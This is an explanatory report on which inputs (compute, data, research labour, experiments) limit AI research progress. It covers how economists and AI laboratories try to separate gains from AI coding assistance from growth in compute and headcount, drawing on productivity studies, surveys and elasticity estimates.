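# Bottleneck shifts in AI research, and whether gains from AI assistance survive controls for compute and data

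## What goes into AI research, and what makes one input the bottleneck?

AI research and development is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. It needs the labour of researchers and engineers, computing power ("compute"), data and time, and these inputs rarely all run short at once. The bottleneck is the input or stage that would speed up research most if expanded, while expanding the others would help little. The bottleneck can shift. For example, a laboratory that buys enough chips may then lack good training data.

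AI systems have recently become a source of research labour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for every human workday. Developers have also been buying much more compute and data. If AI progress speeds up, help from AI systems is therefore only one possible cause, and measuring its contribution requires accounting for all the other inputs.

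### One improvement, from idea to finished model

A researcher might suspect that a language model would learn more if a stricter filter removed repetitive and badly written pages from its training text. A laboratory can think of many such changes, so at this stage it most needs judgement about which to pursue. AI systems can supply some of this judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, and in some cases beat human experts. However, two of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that AI systems can easily produce many ideas, and that telling the good ones from the bad is harder.

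Engineers and AI agents then write and debug the filter and assemble the datasets. The input is labour, but AI labour runs on chips, and the computation the agents use is research inference compute. Outsiders know almost nothing about what laboratories spend on it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of AI systems that speed up AI research, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found no public figures. They could cite only OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

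Next the team trains small models on filtered and unfiltered text and compares them. These trial runs use experiment compute, which means operations spent on testing ideas rather than on a model for release. The runs also take time, and faster coding does not shorten them. Small trials can also mislead. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A promising filter may therefore need a second, much larger trial.

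Someone must then decide whether the filter goes into the next large model. The decision takes few working hours, but only a few people can make it. Pistillo and colleagues find that humans still control such go/no-go decisions, including approval of a costly training run. The full run uses the filtered data and training compute, which is the operations spent on a model that the company releases or uses. Training compute is often the smaller part of the computing bill. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments.

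Evaluation comes last. Researchers test the finished model, look for patterns in the results, and use what they find to come up with the next idea. AI systems already help with charts and comparing runs.

### Finding the bottleneck

A list of inputs does not show which one limits the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking laboratory managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both. An imaginary laboratory can illustrate the possible answers. It has 100 researcher-weeks and 60 blocks of chip time a month, and each trial run needs one researcher-week and one block.

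| Change | Researcher-weeks | Blocks of chip time | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Twice the researchers | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Twice the compute | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Twice both | 200 | 120 | 120 |

Compute is the bottleneck at first. Doubling it raises output by two thirds, from 60 trials to 100, because the laboratory has only enough researchers for 100 trials. After that, labour is the bottleneck.

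Economists describe this with elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. For an output Y and an input X, it equals (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y). At the laboratory's starting point, 1% more compute yields 1% more trials, an elasticity of one, while 1% more researchers yields no more trials, an elasticity of zero. In practice, a team short of chips can usually design smaller trials or choose them more carefully, so elasticities lie between zero and one. If the elasticity of research output to compute were a constant 0.7, doubling compute would multiply output by 2 to the power 0.7, or about 1.6.

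If a researcher-week costs $8,000 and a block of chip time costs $5,000, the laboratory pays $800,000 for labour and $300,000 for compute. Labour makes up almost three quarters of this budget, but adding more would achieve nothing, so a large expense is not necessarily a bottleneck.

A good objection is that a sensible manager would move money from salaries to chips rather than leave 40 researcher-weeks idle every month. In Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, a firm that minimises its costs buys each input until the price is proportional to what one more unit adds to output. Multiplying both sides by the quantity bought shows that spending on each input is proportional to its elasticity. If doubling every input doubles output, the elasticities add up to one, so each input's share of spending equals its elasticity and the bottleneck could be identified from the firm's accounts.

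The argument assumes that the firm is free to adjust its inputs. It fails when a supplier cannot deliver chips for another year, and it does not apply to elapsed time, which has no price. A firm may also misjudge its needs, so that its spending reflects only its beliefs about the inputs. The OpenAI figure above is also inconclusive, because experiments account for 90% of compute, not 90% of all research spending, which includes salaries and data.

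Expert opinion on the bottleneck is mixed. Pistillo and colleagues cite leading researchers who think that a company employing all the most brilliant people in the world, but with a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than the field makes today. This is a guess about an untested extreme case, and it is little help in predicting the effect of doubling either input now. In the interview study, data quality or quantity came up as a limiting factor in five interviews. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds that the evidence on compute is mixed and that the data constraint varies a great deal between domains. A laboratory may well have a different bottleneck in mathematics than in, say, medicine.

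### Measuring progress and subtracting the inputs

Research gains and purchases are usually compared in units of compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability. If the stricter filter lets a model reach the same capability with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Despite its name, algorithmic efficiency rises with better data, as in this example, as well as with better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

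Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that triples its training compute and doubles its efficiency has six times the effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates yearly growth for the whole field by multiplying a 1.5-fold gain from cheaper hardware, a 2.5-fold gain from higher spending and a 3-fold gain from algorithmic efficiency. The result is a little over 11, which the paper rounds down to ten.

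Capability needs its own measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI, a research institute, gives each model by combining results from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which comes from the statistics of testing people and uses the pattern of results to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Two models fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). A single point has no meaning outside that scale, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats as a trade-off of combining so many tests. The method uses no information about a model's release date or training compute, so an analyst can compare scores with compute without having already assumed a relationship between them.

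That comparison is a form of growth accounting. Economists measure the growth in an economy's output, subtract the contributions of labour and capital, and call the remainder the residual. With AI, analysts measure the rise in capability and subtract what growth in training compute alone would have produced. The residual is their estimate of progress in algorithmic efficiency.

The estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency is sensitive to the assumed effect of compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. If the best score rises by 15 points in a year while training compute grows fourfold, the added compute accounts for 6.5 × ln 4, or about 9 points. The remaining 6 points correspond to a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 2.5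 times. If the true slope were 5 points instead of 6.5, compute would account for only about 7 points, and the efficiency gain would be about fivefold.

Estimates are as imprecise as this suggests. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho gives a best guess of ten times a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. One reason is that companies have published little about their training compute, especially for the later stages of training. The residual includes errors in the compute figures, unmeasured improvements in data, and the effects of training aimed at the benchmarks, which raises scores more than usefulness.

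Even a perfectly measured residual would include more than the contribution of AI assistance, because people and experiments also improve algorithmic efficiency, and both have multiplied. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Isolating AI's contribution therefore also requires subtracting the efficiency gains that the additional researchers and experiments would have produced without help from AI.

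### What has been scarce since 2012

The input that people in the field regarded as scarcest has changed at least twice since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet set a new standard in image recognition. For much of the following decade, that input was compute. Larger models trained with more compute kept improving, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. Research also eased the shortage by cutting the compute needed to match AlexNet's result about threefold a year.

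Language models then made the supply of text a concern. Progress had relied heavily on internet data and demonstrations by human experts, and neither grows as fast as chip purchases can. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study showed that developers could get better models from the same compute by raising the ratio of training text to model size. Developers responded by filtering text more heavily and using synthetic text, which other models write. Genewein and colleagues still list a shortage of high-quality data among the things that could block progress, though they think that training on data models generate through their own interactions may overcome it fairly smoothly.

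With the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, attention moved to tasks with checkable answers. A developer lets the model attempt a mathematics or programming task many times and rewards the attempts that pass an automatic check. This requires many well-made tasks and the compute to run the attempts. According to the Epoch AI essay, OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data-related costs, including such training environments. Ho also thinks that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, the shortage of tasks could matter only after compute had grown. Compute did not necessarily become plentiful, though. This sequence is based on what people worried about, and nobody measured the elasticities at each step.

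### Better research or more inputs?

AI capabilities can improve faster because of better research, more inputs, or both, and the trend line looks the same in each case. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That still leaves open how much of the speed-up came from AI assistance and how much from additional experiments, researchers and training tasks. METR attributes most of it to AI, but outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

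The two explanations imply different futures. If progress depends on buying more compute and data, it should slow when electricity, capital or good data runs short. If AI assistance has made research itself more productive, progress could stay fast after those purchases level off, and each better model might speed up work on the next. The gains from AI assistance may also be real but depend on scale, because some improvements in method help only in larger training runs. In that case, a shortage of compute would hold back even a laboratory with excellent AI researchers.

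## Where does the bottleneck move when AI writes the code?

At some AI companies, AI systems now write most of the code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. Research does not speed up in the same proportion, because a project also needs ideas, experiments and analysis, which take as long as before unless AI helps with them too.

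### When only part of a project gets faster

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up, also applies to research projects. If a project takes ten weeks, four of them for coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 weeks because the other six weeks of work are unchanged.

| Stage | Weeks before | Weeks after |
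|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 1 | 1 |
| Coding | 4 | 0.4 |
| Waiting for experiments | 4 | 4 |
| Analysis | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6.4 |

The project finishes 1.56 times as fast (10/6.4). In general, if work that takes a fraction p of the time becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). As s grows, p/s approaches 0 and the factor approaches 1/(1 − p). Here p is 0.4, so even instant coding would make the project only about 1.67 times as fast.

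Waiting for experiments takes as long as before, but its share of the project has risen from 40% to 62.5% because coding is faster. Better coding tools can now save at most another 0.4 weeks, while halving the wait would save two, so the bottleneck has moved from coding to experiments.

The calculation assumes that the researcher does nothing else while the experiments run, but she might start a second project. Each project used to take six weeks of her time and now takes 2.4, so she could complete 2.5 times as many a year. The laboratory would then need enough chips to run 2.5 times as many experiments.

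Amdahl's law also assumes that the work itself stays the same. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it, including tests, charts and tools they would once have skipped. Only some of this extra code is valuable, so the amount of code is a poor measure of how much research gets done.

### Growth spurts

A similar limit applies to the algorithms that AI helps to improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training a model requires two processes and their compute costs add up. Overall algorithmic efficiency A then depends on the efficiencies of the two processes, A₁ and A₂:

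1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only A₂. In an invented example, a training run uses 50 units of compute to update the model and 50 to generate the task attempts it learns from. AI systems keep finding ways to halve the compute needed to generate attempts, but they cannot reduce the compute needed for updates.

| Times AI has halved the cost of attempts | Compute for updates | Compute for attempts | Total | Gain in overall efficiency from the latest halving |
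|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 50 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 50 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 6% |

The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ is A₁/(A₁ + A₂), the share of compute used to generate attempts. It starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.06 after four halvings.

This matters because a more efficient training run produces a more capable model, which can then help improve A₂ again. This feedback loop may accelerate progress while the elasticity is high. As the elasticity falls, each improvement in A₂ does less for the next model, and the loop weakens. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". In the example, overall efficiency can at most double while the cost of updates stays at 50.

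Progress picks up again if AI begins to improve A₁ as well. Once AI has halved the cost of attempts four times, halving the cost of updates would cut the total from 53 units to 28, a gain of almost 90%. The model holds A₁ fixed to isolate what AI contributes, but human researchers can also work on A₁, and a laboratory would presumably move people there as AI took over the rest. Progress would then slow to roughly the pace of their work instead of stopping.

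A spurt can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency can improve only twofold. Extrapolating from the early part of a spurt therefore risks overestimating later progress. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take many resources to test. Nobody has yet documented which algorithms benefit most.

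### Where the extra code goes

If these models are right, output should rise most at the stage AI has taken over and much less in finished work. The best evidence comes from ordinary software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined the developers' public activity with records of their AI use, then estimated how output changed after developers adopted AI by comparing them with matched developers.

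Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Releases, the versions published for others to use, rose by only 30%. This may understate the gain in finished software, because a release can contain more changes than it used to. But the researchers also found moderately more new apps and no increase in total usage across four large app marketplaces.

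They explain the gap by human bottlenecks later in production, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This quantity measures how easily one input can replace another. Near zero, both inputs must grow together, and above one, either can largely stand in for the other. Economists often represent it with this formula, in which X and Z are the inputs, β is the weight on X, and σ is the elasticity of substitution:

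Y = [βX^ρ + (1 − β)Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If AI effort and human effort have equal weight, increasing AI effort tenfold while human effort stays the same raises output by only 26%. Further increases in AI effort add almost nothing.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the next stage, code review. It followed 802 developers at one mid-sized business software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

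Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Because part of that rise may have had other causes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate was an increase by a factor of 1.46. Two methods that used only developers who had not yet adopted AI as the comparison group gave gains of roughly 14% and 18%, and the larger was not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that gains grew as people used the tools more, and that both methods wrongly attribute that growth to general changes over time. AI adoption fairly clearly raised output, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

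Meanwhile, the number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company coped largely by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

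Human review could have become a hard bottleneck, but automated review eased the pressure. The shift caused no obvious drop in quality, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues warn that reversals do not capture every defect or any loss of maintainability. A firm can therefore keep its pace by leaving more of the checking to AI and discover defects or maintenance problems only later.

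Evidence from open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and uses human code review as a rough measure of human attention. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap vanished after weighting by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests by a human working with AI closed without explicit review.

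The general pattern probably carries over to AI research, because people still perform some of the later stages, but the numbers may differ. Software teams wait for reviewers and release decisions, while research teams mostly wait for experiments, which faster review does not shorten. AI laboratories also do much of their work in recent code, so they may gain more at the coding stage than an average firm. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

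### Output inside AI companies

Epoch AI examined a case closer to AI research, the public codebase of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and used the median estimate. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with more than 24 hours of estimated work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

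No engineer could keep doing 24 hours of unassisted work a day, so AI almost certainly contributed. But the estimates are rough. On the median pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats them as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else. Codex is a product that its engineers can improve without training a new model, so the study provides evidence about software engineering at an AI company and very little about research.

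Anthropic reports that, across its whole workforce, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, up from 2.5 times in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. In a note on METR's website, Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this implies for research uplift, the ratio of researchers' output with AI assistance to their output without it. The conclusion is his own, and others at METR disagree with it.

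Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. If research also needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the amount of code, because researchers would have twice as much time for other work and would need twice as much code to go with it. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that either researchers have found worthwhile uses for the extra code or many of the extra lines are worth little.

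Kwa's main calculation assumes the added lines of code are as useful as the earlier ones. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula with an elasticity of substitution of one, in which research output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of other work. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. This result changes little when the elasticity varies between 0.5 and 2. If extra code were a poor substitute for other work, researchers would have shifted their time away from coding. AI must then have made coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times the code, and the freed time raised output elsewhere. If extra code were a good substitute, researchers would have spent more time on coding, and a speed-up of less than five times would explain the eightfold increase.

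The larger uncertainty is how much a line of code is worth. AI systems may write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Taking a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's multiple from 8 to 4.4. With that lower multiple, research uplift is only 1.84 to 2.08 in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code. Kwa's colleagues also use AI to build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate diagram of a project's tasks.

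Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research. This is a generous assumption when code takes little effort and, as he notes, is often fun to produce. His model also fits poorly with the low elasticity that Demirer and colleagues found in ordinary software. Their elasticity is between AI and human effort, while his is between coding and other work, so the two can differ. Still, an elasticity of 0.3 in his model would require AI to have made coding about 114 times faster. If frontier research has bottlenecks as tight as those in ordinary software, much of Anthropic's additional code probably contributes little.

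### Trials and self-reports

METR measured uplift more directly in early 2025 by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task done by 16 experienced open-source developers. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. Coding tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

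METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, since many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a single task had taken.

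Randomised trials have become harder to run just as the tools have become more useful, and much of the recent evidence comes from surveys. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on which of three wordings the question used.

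A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved two days, but if the project hardly needed a dashboard, the research has gained little. The value of the work is a better measure of research uplift than the time saved, though it is harder to judge.

Several details of the survey suggest that even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was not random. But METR's staff may be too sceptical because of the earlier trial, or may do work that AI helps with less.

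Anthropic reported a higher figure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report it published with the model in April 2026. Its staff self-reported a productivity gain of about four times. According to METR, the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate.

Anthropic said in the same system card that AI had fallen well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Progress also depends on compute, so it may not speed up as much as researchers' output does. Kwa cites a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace rises with labour to the power 0.55 when compute stays the same. By this formula, an uplift of 2.83 would make progress 1.77 times as fast, which might fit Anthropic's statement, but a true fourfold uplift would more than double the pace, to about 2.1 times.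 If the formula is even roughly right, Anthropic's assessment of its progress is a reason to doubt its employees' estimates of their productivity.

### Will choosing experiments remain a human job?

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, more than twice as many as data. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the ideas harder. Two of them thought the hard part was validating ideas. These are counts of what came up in conversation, so they do not rank the constraints, and the participants were not a random sample.

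Researchers disagree about whether this kind of judgement will be hard to automate. A doctoral student in the study argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few in advance. Models tend to learn what is typical in their training data, which prepares them poorly for spotting exceptions. The problem may be worse where testing an idea properly requires a large training run, because a laboratory can afford few such runs to learn from.

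A professor in the same study saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. He described much of AI research as an enormous search through the decisions that affect a model, such as its training settings, and said AI can carry out that search given enough compute. A scientist at a leading AI company thought human time would stop being a major constraint once a model could evaluate and rank its own answers.

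The disagreement is partly about what drives progress. If most progress comes from many small changes with measurable results, a system that tries variations and keeps the best ones could achieve a lot without exceptional taste. If progress depends on occasional new concepts, such a system might optimise existing methods and then stall, much like the growth spurt above.

The interviews predate the 2026 models, and some newer evidence favours automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Anthropic was testing its own model, and making individual decisions is a narrower task than choosing what to work on for a year. According to the Mythos system card, the acceleration was mainly in engineering, with less in research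 judgement. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study that found weaknesses in AI systems' taste and execution, and another in which AI-generated research ideas rated well against human ones, though ideas that reviewers like may still fail when tested.

AI will probably take over some of this judgement, starting with decisions whose results a laboratory can check quickly and cheaply. But even if AI handled the coding, ideas and analysis of the ten-week project instantly, the team would still wait four weeks for its experiments, so the project would finish only 2.5 times as fast. To go any faster, the team would need quicker or fewer experiments.

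## Can more research labour make up for limited compute?

Extra labour, human or AI, can shorten the wait for experiments if it makes some of them smaller, shorter or unnecessary. A researcher with more time or AI help can test an idea on a smaller model, stop a failing run early, or work out from earlier results that an experiment is not worth running. People who study AI progress disagree about how much compute a laboratory can save this way. The answer matters because AI labour may grow much faster than the supply of chips.

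### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated indirectly that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. It started from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total, and compared this total with its own estimates of what the final runs cost. The documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections.

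In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked for the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had disclosed their compute spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
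| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that can learn from its leading competitors should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model family, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

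The remaining 80% to 90% covers experiments, but also generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, which differ from shares of computing operations because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Jobs fail, and researchers stop to look for bugs.

AI agents now use some of the same chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new model, reports a hundredfold rise in the share of research compute used for coding inference. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, but it could now be 2% or 50%. OpenAI cautioned that such adoption figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

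According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips, running more agents leaves fewer for experiments.

The same publication gives some evidence that those chips are scarce. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute used by Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, although OpenAI did not report how valuable those were. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record that month, but the company's compute had grown too, so the record is weak evidence that AI labour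 was responsible for the increase.

### A formula with a ceiling

The substitution formula introduced above for software can also combine research labour L, whether human or AI, with experiment compute E:

F = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, a is the weight on labour, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If today's labour and compute are both set to 1, today's research effort is also 1.

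Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and research effort approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With a at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. With ρ at −0.4, it is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, more labour could make progress at most 32 times as fast as today in the first case and about 5.7 times in the second.

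| Labour compared with today | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

These values of ρ correspond to elasticities of substitution of 0.71, 0.83 and 1. All three give similar results with ten times the labour, so a laboratory at that stage would struggle to tell from its own progress which was right. With a million times the labour, the slowest and fastest cases differ by a factor of almost 200.

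The ceiling is just as sensitive to a, the elasticity of research effort to labour at the starting point, though a gets less attention. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling would be 243 if a were two thirds instead of a half, and under 8 if a were one third.

### Estimates from four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution for AI research itself. They collected data up to 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023), which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

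They inferred the elasticity from what the companies bought. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee, and it will shift further if compute can easily replace labour. In their model,

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is experiment compute, H is headcount, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same. With σ at 1, the company doubles its compute per employee and continues to divide its spending as before. With σ at 2, it quadruples its compute per employee, so compute takes up more of the budget. With σ at 0, it changes nothing.

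Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the laboratories increased their compute per employee by far more than the fall in price. An elasticity this high would make labour and compute good substitutes. Limited compute would then put no ceiling on progress, and a laboratory short of chips could keep advancing by adding researchers.

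Their other version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because a trial that was informative for a 2016 model may be far too small for a 2024 one. The input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is proportional to experiment compute divided by training compute. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

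An invented laboratory shows how one assumption can reverse the answer. Its wages and headcount stay the same throughout.

| | First year | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of compute | 1 | 0.1 |
| Experiment compute per researcher | 1 | 1,000 |
| Compute needed for a near-frontier experiment | 1 | 1,000 |
| Price of a near-frontier experiment | 1 | 100 |
| Near-frontier experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |

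Measured in compute, the price fell tenfold and the laboratory bought a thousand times as much, which implies an elasticity of 3. The same purchases imply an elasticity of 0 when measured in experiments, because the price of an experiment rose a hundredfold and the laboratory still bought one per researcher. The disagreement is over whether researchers benefit from the amount of compute or from the number of experiments they can run with it.

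Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but adding training compute to the calculation completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version described research correctly.

The data are weak, especially for the second version. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute, so they took a report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true one was constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge. This is because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so all the information about substitution comes from changes in headcount, which includes sales and office staff. They also pieced together many of the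 wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and guessed which chips each company was using.

Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks give qualitatively similar results, which is a little generous to the first version. Its estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. An elasticity of 0.89 is below the dividing line at 1, although its standard error of 0.10 means it could easily be 1. If a is 0.5, it would cap research at about 300 times today's pace, so compute would hardly hold research back at first. The second version's estimates are close to zero or negative in every check.

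Nearly all the data also predate useful AI help with research, and all workers in the model are equally good. Between 2014 and 2024, laboratories could hire more people, but not researchers who thought a hundred times faster. The study is therefore a better guide to the effect of adding people than of adding more capable AI systems.

### Are factories a good guide to AI research?

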